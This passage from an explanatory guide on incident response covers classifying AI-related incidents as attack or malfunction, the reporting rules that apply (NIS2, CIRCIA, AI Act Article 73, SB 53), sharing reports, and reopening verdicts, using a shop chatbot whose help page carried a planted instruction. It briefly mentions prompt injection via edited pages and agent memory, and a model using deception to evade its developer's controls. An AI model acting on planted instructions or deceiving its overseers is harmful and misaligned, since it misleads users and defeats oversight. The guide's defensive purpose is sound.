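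Suppose the security staff say "attack" because of the strange address, the engineers say "malfunction" because they released an update at 13:40, and the provider says its model is normal. All three statements may be true. The commander should rely on each party's opinion only for the components it can see, then ask each party what test would change its mind. Replaying the requests with the old release and the new page, then with the new release and the old page, would show whether the page or the update produced the reply.

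If the provider doesn't answer, the entry for its part is "no usable records". The coalition wants contracts to define each company's role in an incident. Useful terms for the shop would specify how quickly the provider must answer, how long it must keep logs and whether it must announce model changes.

The commander can act without waiting for agreement, because suspending the editor's account is worthwhile whether the chance of an attack is 50%, as the engineer estimates, or 80%. Some disagreements also disappear once people record which system each verdict covers. Hugging Face and OpenAI could therefore correctly file different verdicts on the same intrusion.

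### How the verdict affects the duty to report

Some reporting laws require a report when a computer system is compromised, and others when there is harm or danger. In the table, NIS2 is the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, and CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Article 73 is part of the EU's AI Act. The EU code is the voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and SB 53 is California's law on the most powerful models.

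| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An event that compromises data or services and has, or could have, serious effects | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Applies through national laws |
| CIRCIA | Most larger companies in 16 sectors | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom | Mandatory reporting not yet in effect |
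| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applicable, but probably without practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
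| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Among the cybersecurity rules, only CIRCIA comes close to covering attacks and leaving malfunctions to other rules. NIS2 covers any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a bad update that stops a hospital's booking system can qualify. The verdict still matters under NIS2 because the early warning must state whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, so responders need a provisional opinion within a day.

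CIRCIA covers an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). On a natural reading, this wording excludes a faulty update that an authorised engineer installed. The wording doesn't require a human adversary, so it could cover an AI agent that breaks into a system by itself.

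The definition is also narrower than the one Raunak and Cihon proposed for attacks on AI, which includes imminent as well as actual danger. A company that catches a planted instruction before the chatbot reads it could therefore have an AI cybersecurity incident under NIST's proposal but nothing to report under CIRCIA. Raunak and Cihon took their definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between companies and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

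Under the AI Act, the cause of the harm makes much less difference. The Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a recruitment system starts illegally rejecting women, its provider has the same 15 days to report the incident whether an adversary poisoned the training data or a contractor mislabelled the data.

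SB 53 also groups together incidents with different causes. A critical safety incident can be the theft of a model's weights that results in injury or death, which is an attack, or loss of control over a model with the same result, which may be a malfunction. It can also be a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. Foo (2025) reports in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that in the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must similarly report serious incidents to the European Commission.

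One incident can fall under several rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that, in sectors with equivalent duties such as those under NIS2, Article 73 would cover only violations of fundamental rights. An electricity company would report a blackout involving its AI system under the sector's rules, and discrimination by that system under the AI Act. The shop probably falls outside every rule in the table. But if it serves EU customers and the intruder reached their personal data, data-protection law would normally require a report within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk.

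### Which rules are in force

CISA sent its final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Major US rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so this one is very unlikely to take effect in December. The National Law Review expects early 2027. The final rule may also differ from the proposal, including in which companies it covers.

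It is less clear whether Article 73 of the AI Act binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The postponement doesn't mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and nearly all of the article that defines those systems has been postponed. A provider could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and the regulation doesn't settle the point.

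The same regulation exempts most systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Official guidance, which the law required by 2 August 2025, is also late. The Commission published a draft that September (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)), and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. A careful provider would start preparing now to meet the deadlines and ask a lawyer whether they already apply to it.

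### Why an unknown cause doesn't stop the clock

The duty to report under Article 73 depends only on the connection between the AI system and the harm, not on whether an adversary interfered with the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that connection or a reasonable likelihood of it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If the provider of the recruitment system learns of the rejections on 1 March 2028, it must report by 16 March, even if finding out who altered the data takes until May.

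The article allows an incomplete first report. An entry such as "Cause undetermined; we are testing for poisoned data and labelling errors" is acceptable, and safer than a confident guess. The Commission's AI Office can fine providers of systems it supervises directly if they answer its questions with incorrect or misleading information.

The reporting period may also start before the provider hears of the incident, because under the article it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. Providers should therefore have their customers pass on serious faults the same day.

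Until a provider has told the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could break this rule by swapping components on the live system, but not by swapping them on a preserved copy.

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline will run from when a company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. An uncertain verdict matters more here, because the company must believe that somebody or something acted without lawful authority. But reasonable belief is a lower standard than proof, so a company that has found a stranger's login can't sensibly wait to establish the complete attack chain before it reports.

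### Sharing the case with other organisations

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a web form, and a community of trusted members receives anonymised data. CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes voluntary sharing between companies and government and includes checklists of what to report about an incident or vulnerability. Some of the legal protection for such sharing came from a 2015 law that expired in September 2025. Congress revived it only temporarily that November, so a company should check whether the law is still in force before sharing.

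CISA also updated its general reporting form on 9 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the form includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and uses ATT&CK to describe the adversary's behaviour. A responder with ATLAS identifiers will have to translate them into ATT&CK. Valid Accounts has an ATT&CK counterpart, but for a technique without one, a plain description is better than the nearest ATT&CK number.

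A report to outsiders should leave out customers' personal details, working passwords and keys, and the names of people or suppliers whom the company only suspects. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing personal data and disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly to the AI provider. The provider will usually need the exact text of an attack prompt to reproduce the fault, but reports to anyone else should leave out a working prompt while other systems remain vulnerable to it. Other recipients need only the type of document that carried the prompt, the affected versions, the dates and any hostile addresses.

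Removing too much detail makes a report useless. For example, "A chatbot gave wrong answers after a content change" would match thousands of incidents. The report should keep the stated confidence and the alternative explanation that hasn't been ruled out, because a reader who sees only "attack" may count the shop's case as confirmed. If the shop later changes its verdict, it should send a correction to everyone who received the original report.

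### When to reopen a verdict

Changing a verdict is often a normal part of the work. The AI Safety Institute notes that many AI incidents first appear as ordinary cybersecurity incidents and are traced to the AI only when the cause is analysed. A team still needs to limit when a verdict can be reopened, or colleagues who disliked it will reopen it repeatedly. The new EU regulation has a usable model. It lets the AI Office reopen a case that it closed on a company's promises if the facts have materially changed, the company breaks a promise, or the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A responder can likewise ask for a new fact, a failed prediction or a flaw in the old evidence before reopening a verdict.

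**The fault returns after the repair.** Suppose the false sentence reappears on page 41 a week after staff deleted it. A nightly job may have restored an old copy of the page, or an intruder may have kept access through another account. The edit history should show which happened. If the nightly job restored it, the original verdict can stand, but a new edit from an unfamiliar address means containment failed.

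Staff may close a case too early when the fault is intermittent. If garbled replies appear at random about twice a week, there is a 56% chance of a weekend without any, even if nobody has repaired the fault. The chance of seeing none falls to 5% over a period of about ten and a half days.

**The repair works, but the cause is unknown.** Restarting a server or restoring an older version may remove a symptom without fixing its cause, as Anthropic's 2024 workaround did. A restart can also clear an injected instruction from an agent's running memory, so its success doesn't justify the "malfunction" verdict that teams are often tempted to record. An accurate entry would be "symptom stopped after restart; cause undetermined", with the evidence kept.

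**Another organisation reports the same symptom.** If a second shop's chatbot also began promising free returns on 6 October, one editor's mistake is unlikely to be the cause. The two shops should check what they have in common. A shared model provider suggests a problem with the model or its servers, and a shared supplier of help-page text suggests a problem with that text. Either could be faulty or compromised, so the match helps locate the cause but does not show intent. Publicity can also create false matches, because people who have read about one chatbot's mistake will test others for it.

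New information may also arrive late, as it did with the Australian Medicare portal, and the logs must still exist when it does. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would require companies to keep the relevant records for two years after their last report. The EU's AI Office has up to five years to penalise an infringement by the providers it supervises, so those providers have reason to keep the main evidence longer.

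When a team reopens a verdict, it should add a new version that records the date and the finding that prompted the change, and leave the old version readable. It also has to revisit the repair. If the verdict changes from malfunction to attack, someone must look for stolen credentials and other affected systems, perhaps months late. If it changes the other way, the team has to find the real fault, tell the authorities it notified, and restore the access of any colleague it locked out.
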